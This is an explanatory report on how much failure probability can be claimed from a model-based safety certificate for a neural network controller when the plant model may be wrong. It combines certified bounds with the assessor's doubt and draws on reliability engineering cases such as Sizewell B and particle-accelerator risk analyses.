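# What failure rate can be claimed from a model-based safety certificate when the model may be wrong

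## Certificates, failure rates and two kinds of uncertainty

A safety certificate for a neural network controller is a mathematical proof that the controlled machine fails with at most a stated probability. The proof is about a plant model, a mathematical description of the machine (the "plant" in control engineering) and its surroundings, including random disturbances. An assessor deciding whether the machine may operate needs a failure rate for the real machine. The proof applies to the real machine only if the model is right, and the assessor can rarely be sure of that. Researchers in software reliability faced the same problem with the computers in nuclear power stations and aircraft, and much of the reasoning about it comes from them.

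### How a certificate works

A neural controller works in a feedback loop. At every time step the network reads the machine's state (for a pendulum, its angle and speed) and outputs an action. The machine then moves to a new state, partly because of the action and partly because of disturbances such as gusts of wind. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, write the loop as

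x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), ω(t)),

where x is the state, u the action and ω a random disturbance with a specified distribution. The function f and that distribution make up the plant model. An engineer supplies both before the proof begins, usually by fitting them to data, and the fit is never perfect.

The engineer also defines a set of goal states and a set of unsafe states. The reach-avoid probability is the chance that a run reaches a goal state without first entering an unsafe state. The definition can include a time limit. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) requires arrival within H steps and takes the lowest probability over all permitted starting states, so the guarantee covers the worst start. The failure probability, one minus the reach-avoid probability, is then the chance that a run enters an unsafe state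 or runs out of time before reaching a goal state.

An exact value is usually too hard to compute, so the proof bounds it with a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value. An example is the money held by a gambler who cannot borrow and plays only losing games. A gambler who starts with one pound has at most a one-in-a-million chance of ever holding a million pounds. The certificate of Žikelić and colleagues is a function V that assigns a non-negative number to every state and corresponds to the gambler's money. V must be at most 1 on every starting state and at least 1/(1 − p) on every unsafe state, where p is the reach-avoid probability to prove. From any state outside the goal where V is below that threshold, the expected value of V must fall by at least some fixed amount in the next step. For p = 0.999999 the threshold is a million. A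 run can then enter an unsafe state only if V rises from at most 1 to at least a million, even though its expected value falls at each step, and the probability of that is at most one in a million. Because the expected fall is always at least the fixed amount, a run that never reaches the threshold ends at the goal with probability 1.

In practice V is a neural network. One program trains it, and a second checks the conditions on a grid of states, using a limit on how steeply the functions can change (a Lipschitz constant) to cover the gaps between grid points. Checking takes a lot of computation when p is high, because V has to rise from 1 to 1/(1 − p) between the starting states and the unsafe ones, and a steep function needs a fine grid. On three small tasks, the highest probabilities Žikelić and colleagues could certify were between 90.4% and 96.7%, which still allows roughly three to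 ten failures in a hundred runs. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, worked with the logarithm of V, which cuts the required rise for p = 0.999999 from a million to about 14. With this change and tighter Lipschitz constants, they certified neural controllers at up to 99.9999%, a failure bound of one in a million.

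These two certificates cover unlimited time. Their safety bounds also hold for any finite run, because the chance of reaching an unsafe state in the first hour cannot exceed the chance of ever reaching one. However, they do not guarantee arrival by a deadline. The finite-horizon version by Mazouz and colleagues, in which the certificate may change from step to step, is better for that. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains the controller and certificate together for systems that evolve in continuous time.

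### What the numbers count

A mission is one run of the finite length that the certificate covers. The certificate guarantees that, in the plant model, the probability of failure per mission is at most ε, the certified bound. The true failure probability, P, is the probability that the real system fails on a randomly chosen mission.

Reliability engineers define "randomly chosen" using an operational profile, which states how often each situation arises in use. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines the failure probability of a learned component as the sum of the profile's probabilities over all inputs on which the network is wrong. If a delivery robot is moved from a dry town to a snowy one, P changes even though the network's weights stay the same.

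The chance of failure can be measured per mission or in other units. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, recommend a failure rate over time for a system that continuously controls something dangerous, and a probability of failure on demand (pfd) for a protection system that acts only when something else has gone wrong, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system. A probability per mission suits jobs with a natural length. They suggest counting flight-control failures per flight because the risk is concentrated at take-off and landing. For road vehicles the usual measure is the pfm, the probability of a fatal or other specified event per mile driven.

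### Chance in the world and ignorance about P

Software can have a failure probability even though a program that fails on some input will fail on it every time, because nobody knows beforehand which inputs those are or when they will turn up. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) calls this randomness aleatory uncertainty, or uncertainty in the world. The failure probability P measures it, and even an assessor who knew P exactly could not say which mission would fail.

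No assessor knows P exactly. This second kind of uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it concerns the assessor's beliefs and can be reduced by more evidence. (Machine-learning researchers use the same two terms for sources of error in a network's predictions, but in this report the first always refers to missions and the second to P.) A statement about safety therefore needs two numbers, a bound on P and the assessor's confidence in that bound. For the claim "P is below 1 in 1,000", the confidence is the assessor's probability that the claim is true, and the doubt is 100% minus the confidence.

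The licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s depended on this distinction. Its computerised protection system was originally required to have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) no worse than 1 in 10,000. Experts could not agree that the evidence gave enough confidence in that figure, and the regulators eventually accepted 1 in 1,000. Bishop and colleagues found no clear answer to how confident anyone had been in either figure, or how confident the regulators had needed to be.

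Bayesian inference is the standard way to update a confidence with evidence. The assessor starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of P. The likelihood is the probability of the observed record under each of those values. The assessor multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the results to add up to one. This gives the posterior, which is what the assessor should believe after seeing the record.

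Suppose an assessor thinks a delivery robot is either good, with P at 1 in 10,000, or bad, with P at 1 in 100, and puts the prior probability of "bad" at 10%. The robot completes 200 missions without failure. A good robot would manage that with probability 0.980, a bad one with probability 0.134. The posterior probability of "bad" is

(0.1 × 0.134) / (0.1 × 0.134 + 0.9 × 0.980),

or about 1.5%. Now make the bad case milder, with P at 1 in 5,000. Such a robot would get through 200 missions with probability 0.961, hardly worse than the good one, and the same clean record moves the assessor's 10% only to 9.8%. Two hundred missions are plenty to expose a failure rate near 1 in 100 and almost useless for telling 1 in 5,000 from 1 in 10,000.

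The example also assumes the assessor has a complete prior, which real assessors seldom have. Conservative Bayesian inference instead uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with the few beliefs the assessor is willing to state.

### What testing alone can show

Operational testing means running the real system under conditions that occur as often as they do in use, and recording failures. In the textbook example, which Bishop and colleagues use, a protection system handles 4,602 demands without a failure, and its assessor can claim with 99% confidence that P, its probability of failure on demand (pfd), is below 1 in 1,000. This follows from Bayes' rule if the prior for P is uniform from 0 to 1. After n failure-free demands, the posterior probability that P exceeds y is (1 − y)^(n+1). For y = 0.001, this first drops below 0.01 at n = 4,602.

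The calculation assumes that the tests are representative, with each situation coming up as often as it does in use, and that the test oracle, meaning whatever determines whether a test passed, detects every failure. An assessor who doubts either assumption has less than 99% confidence, and how much less is generally a matter of expert judgment.

Littlewood (2007), in *Limits to Dependability Assurance*, points out that the same record of 4,602 clean demands also gives 90% confidence in a pfd below 1 in 2,000, and 50% confidence in one below about 1 in 6,700. Any claim can be made with some level of confidence, so a claim is of little use unless that level is stated. He asks whether anyone would board an aircraft if the regulator were 0.1% confident in its flight software.

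For 99% confidence the number of failure-free trials is roughly 4.6 divided by the claimed probability, so each extra factor of ten in the claim costs ten times the testing:

| Claimed failure probability per trial | Failure-free trials for 99% confidence | Time on one machine, at an hour per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,602 | 192 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.6 million | 525 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 4.6 billion | 525,000 years |

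The last row is the requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft, which must have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini consider the figure sensible because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many such systems. But they object that nobody can demonstrate it by testing. Instead of 99% confidence, they ask only for a 50% chance that the system will run for another billion hours without failing. Even then, an assessor who starts from ignorance must first see a billion failure-free hours, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine.

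Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, set a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. They calculated that testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a single failure with one unit on test, or 114 years with 10,000 units. Budgets for equipment of this kind rarely allow more than ten. Testing remains impractical even if faults are repaired as they appear, because the faults that show up often are repaired first and the rest take longer and longer to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the debugging records of six programs and estimated that the last necessary repair alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing. RAND, the American research organisation, has done a similar calculation for self-driving cars, in miles.

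Some of this difficulty has eased. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing makes very long simulated tests feasible, and say they never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can support. But once the number of tests is no longer the constraint, testing is limited instead by doubts about the test equipment and the oracle. A vehicle simulator also has to model the road and everything on it, so the tester is again relying on a plant model.

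### Why assessors want a proof as well

If tests can contribute so little at these levels, the assessor needs most of the confidence before testing starts. Littlewood and Strigini consider a system that must have even odds of running for a million hours without failure, when only a thousand hours are available for testing. The assessor more or less has to believe beforehand that the system meets this requirement. A good track record is a weak basis for that belief. If the assessor began with no opinion about a development method, and it has since succeeded ten times out of ten, the probability that it succeeds the next time is only 11/12.

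A proof covers every state in the model at once, including combinations of events that might not occur in a thousand years of operation, and it requires no missions. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini had two reservations about proofs. The first was that a proof may contain a mistake, though they expected better techniques to make this much rarer. The second was that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its environment, while the product has to work in the real environment. They saw no prospect of formal methods removing the second problem, and the neural certificates of the past few years have not removed it either, because they are theorems about f and the distribution of ω.

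Suppose a certificate has ε at one failure in 1,000,000 missions, the level that Badings and colleagues reached. An assessor compares the plant model with what is known about the real machine and concludes that there is a 1% probability that P is greater than ε. This 1% is the model doubt, δ, and it comes from the assessor's judgment, not from the theorem. The assessor can now claim with 99% confidence that P is at most 1 in 1,000,000. Reaching the same confidence by testing alone would take 4.6 million failure-free missions. The remaining 1% covers every case in which the model is wrong enough to break the bound, and in those cases the certificate puts no limit on P.

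## The bound that doubt about the model adds to a certificate

The assessor in the running example has a certified bound of 1 in 1,000,000 and a doubt of 1%. A regulator or insurer usually wants a single number, the probability that the next mission fails. To supply it, the assessor must also say how bad things could be if the certified bound does not hold. The argument has three premises:

1. In the plant model, the controlled system fails with probability at most ε per mission.
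2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the real failure probability P is also at most ε.
3. If P is greater than ε, its average value is at most u.

The probability of failure on a randomly chosen mission is then at most

(1 − δ)ε + δu.

This follows from the law of total probability. The assessor's probability of failure on the next mission is the average of P over the values the assessor thinks possible. Values up to ε have a total weight of 1 − δ and an average of at most ε. Values above ε have a total weight of δ and an average of at most u. The bound still holds if the assessor's doubt is smaller than δ, because weight then moves from u to the smaller ε.

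Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, apply the same sum to a newly certified aircraft. They assume 99% confidence in a claim of one catastrophic failure in a billion flights, and a failure probability of at most 1 in 1,000 if the claim is false. The sum is about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the claimed figure. They cap P itself when the claim is false, but a limit on its average in that case is enough.

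The plant model does not appear in the sum. The proof matters only because it gives the assessor a reason to believe that P is at most ε.

### What the doubt measures

δ is the probability that P exceeds ε. The probability that the model is inaccurate would be of no use as δ, because every plant model is inaccurate and that probability is 100%. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) make a similar distinction between correct and adequate models in *Probing the Improbable*, a paper on estimates of catastrophic risk. A model is adequate if it predicts the relevant features of a system as precisely as the purpose requires. Newtonian mechanics is adequate for many purposes, but not for predicting the orbits of electrons.

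The certified bound can hold even if the model is inaccurate. For example, the engineer may have assumed stronger gusts than the machine ever meets. The proof may also be loose, with the exact failure probability in the model well below ε. Small errors in the model then don't push P above ε.

A model that is right almost all the time can still be inadequate for a bound of 1 in 1,000,000. Suppose a delivery robot meets wet leaves on a steep ramp once in 100,000 missions, the plant model omits them, and the robot fails whenever it meets them. P is then at least 1 in 100,000, ten times the certified bound. An engineer who checked the model against 10,000 real missions would have a 90% chance of never seeing the problem.

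Errors outside the plant model also count towards δ. Ord and colleagues divide a scientific argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, any of which can fail. For a neural certificate, the theory includes the mechanics behind the plant model, and the calculations include the program that checks the certificate. Even if the plant model were perfect, a bug in that program could cause it to approve a controller with P above ε.

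Only some flaws in the argument push P above ε, so δ can be smaller than the probability of a flaw. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the argument has a flaw, and only one flaw in ten pushes P above ε. Then δ is 1%, and u is the average of P in those 1% of cases. Multiplying u by 10% instead would overstate the risk tenfold, because it treats every flaw as one that pushes P above ε.

### The most pessimistic case

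The safest choice of u is 1, since no probability can be higher. Bishop and colleagues derived the bound for this case in 2011, while studying when an argument they had met in the licensing of Sizewell B is justified. In that argument, an expert who is fairly sure that P is below 1 in 10,000 claims only 1 in 1,000 to be on the safe side, and then treats 1 in 1,000 as certain.

Their expert states a single belief, that P is at most y with probability 1 − x. Many priors fit that belief. To find the one with the highest average, take the probability that lies between 0 and y and move it all to y, then take the probability that lies between y and 1 and move it all to 1. The result is a prior with weight 1 − x at y and weight x at 1, and its average is

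y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy.

This is the general bound with y as ε, x as δ, and u equal to 1.

An expert who believes the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 and wants to claim 1 in 1,000 therefore needs 99.91% confidence in that belief. With 99% confidence, the expert can claim only about 1 in 99. Because x and y have symmetrical roles in the formula, the bound can never be smaller than the doubt. With 1% doubt about a proof that the system never fails, the bound would still be 1 in 100. Bishop and colleagues call the result very conservative and think it unlikely to be useful in practice by itself, although a record of failure-free operation improves it quickly.

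### Why a tighter certificate changes so little

In the running example, with u = 1, the bound is 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 1 in 100. If the assessor can justify u = 1 in 1,000, the bound falls to about 1.1 in 100,000. The table gives these results and some variations in millionths, so 1 means a failure probability of 1 in 1,000,000.

| Certified bound (ε) | Model doubt (δ) | Result with u = 1 (millionths) | Result with u = 1 in 1,000 (millionths) |
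|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 10,001 | 11 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,001 | 2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1,100 | 101 |

Making the certificate a thousand times tighter lowers the result by 0.01% with u = 1, and by 9% with u = 1 in 1,000. Cutting the doubt to a tenth lowers it by 90% and 82% respectively. Once ε is well below δu, further work on the proof has almost no effect on the risk of the next mission. Bishop and colleagues (2024) add that a tighter claim helps in the long run, because the bound moves towards ε as failure-free missions accumulate.

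The table overstates even these small gains, because it holds the doubt at 1% while ε shrinks. If P exceeds 1 in 1,000,000, it also exceeds 1 in 1,000,000,000, so on the same evidence an assessor must doubt the tighter bound at least as much, and probably more.

It may then be better to claim less with more confidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes how developers of the most capable AI systems can argue for a very strong safety claim or for a weaker one in which they have more confidence. Going by the table, the better choice depends on u. A certified bound of 1 in 10,000 with 0.1% doubt gives an overall failure bound about one-ninth as high as 1 in 1,000,000 with 1% doubt if u is 1, but about nine times as high if u is 1 in 1,000.

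### One fault in every vehicle

All vehicles with the same controller and the same conditions of use share a single probability of failure per mission, P. In the worst case behind a result of 1 in 100, there is a 99% chance that P is 1 in 1,000,000 and a 1% chance that every vehicle fails on every mission. The result averages these two possibilities, weighted by how likely the assessor considers each, so it does not mean that one in every hundred of the fleet's missions will fail.

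Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, illustrates the average with an example. If 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most 1 in 10 million per flight, and the other 10% have a probability of 1 in 100, a passenger who boards a new model and knows nothing else about it faces a risk of up to about 1 in 1,000, even though no model has that accident probability. Similarly, one can think of δ as the share of similar certificates whose bounds are false.

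The difference matters as soon as anyone asks about more than one mission. Bishop and colleagues warn against taking the bound for a single demand, y* = x + y − xy, and using (1 − y*)^m as the probability of surviving m demands. The reason is visible in the algebra. Since 1 − y* equals (1 − x)(1 − y), raising it to the power m applies the doubt m times, as if the assessor drew a new plant model before every mission. The model is either good enough or not, so the doubt should count once. Under the two-point prior, the probability of surviving m missions is

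(1 − x)(1 − y)^m.

For 100 missions in the running example, the mistaken formula gives 37% and the correct one gives 99%.

Consider the first million missions of a fleet, with u = 1 in 1,000, and suppose that P is exactly ε or exactly u. There is a 99% probability that P is ε, in which case the expected number of failures is one, and a 1% probability that P is u, in which case it is a thousand, all with the same cause. The overall expected number is therefore about 11. It would be the same if failures arrived independently at a steady rate of 1.1 in 100,000, but the chance of completing the million missions without a failure would then be about 1 in 59,000, compared with 36% when the fault is shared. An insurer would need very different reserves for independent failures than for a shared fault.

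However, one repair can remove a shared fault from every vehicle. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, models a fleet that stops operating after each dangerous failure while engineers look for the cause. If they have a 10% chance of finding and correctly repairing the fault each time, the fault is expected to cause ten failures over the fleet's life, however many missions it runs. The figure of a thousand failures in the example above applies when nobody intervenes.

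### The same argument about particle accelerators

Ord and colleagues reached the same sum from a different direction. They consider a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. With X for the catastrophe and A for the event that the report's argument is sound, they write

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A),

where P( ) means "the probability of". The report supplies only P(X | A). If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a far likelier explanation than an event with odds of a billion to one.

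Their main example is the fear that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. A safety analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American accelerator, put the probability that it would create a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk. After the machine had been running for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the argument. It used the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been left to observe the Earth's destruction. The corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, so the reported bound still held despite the flaw.

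*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who co-wrote a risk analysis of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a black hole made there would cause a disaster. When the stated probability is that small, almost all the remaining risk lies in the chance that the reasoning is wrong. In 2008 the LHC had an ordinary industrial accident in its helium cooling system. According to *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), the accident fell outside the range that the risk model had assumed to be credible, and engineers had to revise both the risk analysis and the protective equipment.

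Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, uncertainty about an argument could just as well mean that the risk is lower than reported. But when the reported probability is close to zero, the true probability can be only slightly lower, though it can be much higher. The same is true of a certificate. In the running example, a P of one in a billion would be less than one millionth below the certified bound, while a P of 1 in 100 would be ten thousand times the bound.

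Another objection is that the reasoning applies to itself, since Ord and colleagues might also be wrong. They accept this, but calculate that even with a 90% chance that reported probabilities should be taken at face value, a 10% chance that their correction is right raises a reported probability of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

They also say that the correction matters only when the stakes are high, and that an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire is not worth the analysis. The correction matters for the decision to license a fleet of delivery robots, even though it may seem negligible for a single delivery, because over a million missions a year a small change in the risk per mission adds up to several accidents.

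### How bad the failure could be

Setting u = 1 allows for a vehicle that fails on every mission if its certified bound is wrong at all. This is hard to believe of a vehicle that has completed even one test drive. Many errors in a plant model would only raise P from 1 in 1,000,000 to, say, 3 in 1,000,000. Bishop and colleagues write in their 2024 paper that false safety claims seem usually not to be very dangerously wrong. In an aviation example from their slides for the paper, u = 1 and a claim of one accident in a million flights, held with 90% confidence, give an accident bound of about 1 in 10 for the first flight of a new aircraft type.

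Experience supports the complaint that such bounds can be much too high. The best failure rate that testing can demonstrate is roughly 1 in 10,000 per hour. Bishop calculated that if each of 100 critical systems on every airliner failed catastrophically at that rate, there would be around 500,000 fatal accidents a year. The actual number of airliner accidents was about 40 a year, from all causes. But an assessor has to decide before the aircraft have flown, when that record isn't yet available.

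An assessor may choose a smaller u, but needs a reason that still holds when the certified bound is false. The certificate cannot justify the choice, because u applies only when that bound is false. Simulated missions in the same plant model cannot justify it either, because the delivery robot would complete a million of them whether or not real ramps have wet leaves on them.

Ord and colleagues applied the same requirement to the LHC. For illustration, they set the acceptable risk at 1,000 expected deaths and assumed that the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The risk would then be acceptable only if the probability of disaster given a flaw was below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a value that low without a substantive argument, since hardly anyone could claim to know the value.

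For a vehicle, some of the evidence can come from real test missions and some from equipment that limits harm when the controller fails. Suppose "failure" means a collision, and the delivery robot has a separate emergency brake that prevents 999 out of 1,000 collisions even if the controller steers straight at an obstacle every time. Then u is at most 1 in 1,000. But if the brake's designers calculated stopping distances using the plant model's friction figure, an icy pavement could make both the controller and the brake fail, and the 999 out of 1,000 figure would not apply when the model is wrong about friction.

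Bishop gives rough limits for what such protection can achieve. Studies of software with several independently designed versions suggest at most a hundredfold reduction in dangerous failures, and human intervention under stress may reduce them by another factor of ten. He also points out that a mistake in the original specification can undermine both the design and the testing, because tests written from the specification miss whatever it omits.

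The value of u must also allow for doubt about the evidence for it. Suppose an assessor wants u = 1 in 1,000 and will state only one belief about the cases in which the certificate has failed. The formula x + y − xy applies again within those cases. The assessor must be 99.91% confident that P is below 1 in 10,000, given that it is above 1 in 1,000,000. A few hundred successful test drives would not normally justify that confidence, and the assessor cannot use the same drives to reduce both δ and u without working out their joint effect.

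Evidence for a weaker claim is still useful. Strigini calls such a claim a backup claim: "even if my main claim is wrong, I can still claim this weaker one". He notes that safety analyses often contain material to support backup claims, which would be superfluous if the main claim were certain, and that regulators are right to welcome it. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025), in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, find that backup arguments for even modest levels of safety improve the bound during early operation.

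In the running example, suppose the backup claim is that P is at most 1 in 1,000, and the assessor allows for P = 1 if the backup claim is also false. If the assessor would be 90% confident in the backup claim given that the certified bound is false, u is about 0.1 and the overall bound falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000. With 99% confidence it falls to about 1 in 9,000, and with 99.9% to about 1 in 48,000.

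## How a plant model can be wrong, and how much error a certificate can allow for

The 1% doubt in the running example covers everything that could push the true failure probability above 1 in 1,000,000. An engineer can account for some of these errors in the proof by showing that the controller is safe for a whole range of plant models instead of one. This makes δ smaller but ε larger. Other errors remain outside the proof however wide the range is.

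### What must be true of the real machine

A certificate for the loop x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), ω(t)) carries over to a real delivery robot if everything in the left-hand column holds.

| What must be true | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Dynamics: f gives the robot's next state | A cold battery weakens the motors, and the robot rolls back down a ramp into traffic |
| Disturbances: ω has the stated distribution | Gusts between tall buildings are stronger than those in the engineer's data |
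| Sensing: the controller receives the state that the model gives it | Low sun dazzles the camera, and the robot places the kerb 30 cm too far away |
| Starting conditions: every mission begins in a permitted state | A worker sets the robot down with one wheel over the kerb |
| Independence over time: one disturbance has no bearing on the next | Gusts come in clusters during a storm |
| Unsafe states: the set contains every outcome that counts as a failure | The engineer listed collisions but not stopping on tram tracks |
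| Software: the robot runs the network and the timing that the checker examined | An overheated processor skips every third control step |

Errors in the disturbance distribution are easy to miss, because a bound of 1 in 1,000,000 depends on gusts that hardly anyone has measured. Suppose the robot tips over in any gust more than 4.75 standard deviations above the mean. If gusts follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the probability of such a gust is about 1 in 1,000,000. If they follow a distribution with the same mean and standard deviation but a heavier tail (Student's t with four degrees of freedom), the probability is about 1 in 780. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2023) notes that engineers often assume normal noise to keep the computation manageable, and that this assumption is a poor approximation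 for a drone in turbulence.

Independence can fail even when the distribution is right at every step. Suppose a strong gust occurs at one step in a hundred, and three in a row tip the robot over. If gusts are independent, the probability of strong gusts at three given steps is 1 in 1,000,000. If half of all strong gusts are followed by another at the next step, the probability is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 400.

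Sensing often needs its own model. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) adds a term for sensor lag to its model of an underwater vehicle, because the vehicle's heading estimate falls behind during turns.

If the set of unsafe states is specified incorrectly, the theorem may be true of the real robot but apply to the wrong events. Bensalem and colleagues point out that an incomplete specification can cause hazards even if nothing malfunctions, and that a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers such hazards.

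### Proving safety for a range of models

An interval Markov model is one way to allow for error in the dynamics or the disturbances. The engineer divides the possible states into a finite number of cells. An ordinary Markov model assigns a single probability to moving from one given cell to another in one step. An interval model assigns a range instead, such as 0 to 0.001, and the proof must hold for every combination of probabilities within the ranges.

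The computation works backwards from the end of the mission. Let W(s, k) be the lowest probability, over everything the ranges allow, of reaching the goal safely from cell s with k steps left. W is 1 in goal cells and 0 in unsafe cells, and it is also 0 in any other cell when no steps are left. Everywhere else,

W(s, k) = min Σ P(s, s′) W(s′, k − 1),

where the sum runs over the possible next cells s′, and the minimum is over all values of P(s, s′) that lie within their ranges and add up to one. To find it, the program first gives every next cell the least probability its range permits. It then hands out the remainder, starting with the worst cell and giving each as much as its range allows. One minus the value of W for the starting cell is ε. Badings and colleagues use a version of this calculation to design the controller as well, choosing in each cell the action with the best worst case.

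Suppose each of the delivery robot's missions includes one steep ramp. In the model, the robot skids there with a probability between 0 and h, and one skid in a thousand ends in a collision, so ε is h/1,000 in the worst case. The assessor puts the probability that the real robot skids more often than 1 time in 1,000 at 0.8%, more often than 1 in 200 at 0.1%, and more often than 1 in 50 at 0.01%. Everything else that could be wrong, such as the camera or the software, adds 0.2 percentage points. The last two columns of the table give the overall bound, (1 − δ)ε + δu, in millionths.

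| Highest skid probability in the range (h) | Certified bound (ε), millionths | Model doubt (δ) | Result with u = 1 in 1,000 | Result with u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1% | 11 | 10,001 |
| 1 in 200 | 5 | 0.3% | 8 | 3,005 |
| 1 in 50 | 20 | 0.21% | 22 | 2,120 |

Widening the range to 1 in 200 makes ε five times as large and cuts δ by more than two-thirds. With u = 1 in 1,000, the overall bound falls from 11 to 8 in a million. Widening the range further to 1 in 50 raises the bound to 22 in a million, because the increase in ε far outweighs the small drop in δu. With u = 1, the widest range gives the best bound, but no range for skids can bring δ below 0.2%, because that much of it has nothing to do with skidding.

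These results treat u as a cap on P itself, like the cap the emergency brake provided. If 1 in 1,000 is only the average of P over the doubtful cases, widening the range changes that average. The wider range removes the mild errors from δ and leaves the severe ones, so the average over the remaining 0.3% could be as high as 3.3 in 1,000. The overall bound would then be 15 in a million, worse than before the engineer widened the range.

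The engineer can treat disturbances similarly, by specifying a set of possible distributions. A common choice is every distribution within a distance r of the one fitted to the data. The distance is the smallest average change in the gusts, in metres per second, that would turn one distribution into the other. The expected value of the certificate function V must then decrease whichever distribution in the set is the true one. If V at the next state changes by at most L for each metre per second of wind, its expected value can be at most L × r higher than under the fitted distribution. The proof therefore still holds if the expected decrease under the fitted distribution exceeds the required decrease by at least L × r. But a bound of 1 in 1,000,000 needs a steep V, which tends to make L large and the allowable r small.

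Such a set can also cover gusts that depend on one another, as long as the distribution of the next gust, given everything that has happened so far, always lies in the set. In the storm described above, though, the chance of a strong gust jumps from 1% to 50%, and a set wide enough to include both probabilities might be too wide for any useful certificate.

The ranges themselves have to come from somewhere. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, learn them while the robot works. For events that happen regularly, an expert supplies an initial rate λ₀ and says how many hours of observation, t₀, it is worth. After n events in t hours, the estimated rate is

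(t₀λ₀ + n) / (t₀ + t).

If experts disagree about λ₀ and t₀, the formula gives a range of estimates, which narrows as t grows.

Catastrophic events are harder to estimate because none have been observed. For these, Zhao and colleagues use a form of conservative Bayesian inference, in which they require only a few probabilities and consider every prior that fits them. In their example, a simulated underwater vehicle cleans the mooring chains of a wind farm, and the probability of serious damage must stay below 5% per mission. They assign a prior probability of roughly 88% to a damage rate below 1 in 100 million per unit of time, 10% to a rate between that and 1 in 10 million, and 2% to a higher rate. After 1,000 units of time without damage, their formula puts the upper end of the estimated rate at about 8 in a million. Almost all of that comes from the 2%, because the formula assigns it to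 the rate that makes the estimate highest.

The vehicle repeats the verification before every cleaning attempt. At the third chain, all eight possible plans for the rest of the mission met the limits on damage and energy. After one failed attempt, seven did, and after two, only five. But the ranges apply only to the model's rates, not to its structure. In this model the vehicle can suffer damage only while cleaning, so there is no rate for a collision between chains, and widening the ranges cannot account for one.

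### Bounds learned from samples

Many guarantees for systems with unknown disturbances have the form "the failure probability is at most ε, with confidence 1 − β". In the method of Badings and colleagues, the engineer collects samples of the noise from experiments, past records or a simulator. The program counts how many samples would carry the machine from one cell into another and uses the counts to calculate a range for each transition probability. More samples give narrower ranges. The program then solves the interval model as before. The probability that the samples give ranges that miss the true values is at most β. If that happens, the bound on failure may be false.

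The guarantee holds only if the samples come from the same distribution as the disturbances the machine will meet. Badings and colleagues also require that this distribution never changes, and that the rest of the plant model is linear and known exactly. β does not account for the chance that these assumptions are false, so an engineer who makes β as small as desired, by taking more samples or accepting wider ranges, does not make them more likely to hold.

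Suppose the engineer of the delivery robot wants to show that a gust strong enough to tip it over has a probability below 1 in 1,000,000 per reading, with β = 1%. This takes about 4.6 million independent readings without such a gust, and a wind gauge that takes ten readings a second collects that many in just over five days. If the five days are in June, the calculation still gives β = 1%, but the readings are little evidence about gusts in January. The readings are also not independent, since more than 100,000 of them can come from one calm afternoon.

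The doubt δ has to cover sampling error and all of these other errors. Before seeing the samples, the assessor can reason that the bound will be false only if some assumption fails, or if every assumption holds but the samples are unrepresentative. So δ is at most the probability that an assumption fails, plus β. With 1% for the assumptions and β = 0.01%, δ is at most 1.01%. Cutting β to one in a billion lowers that limit only to about 1%. In either case, quoting β as the doubt would understate it at least a hundredfold.

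### Measuring the gap between model and machine

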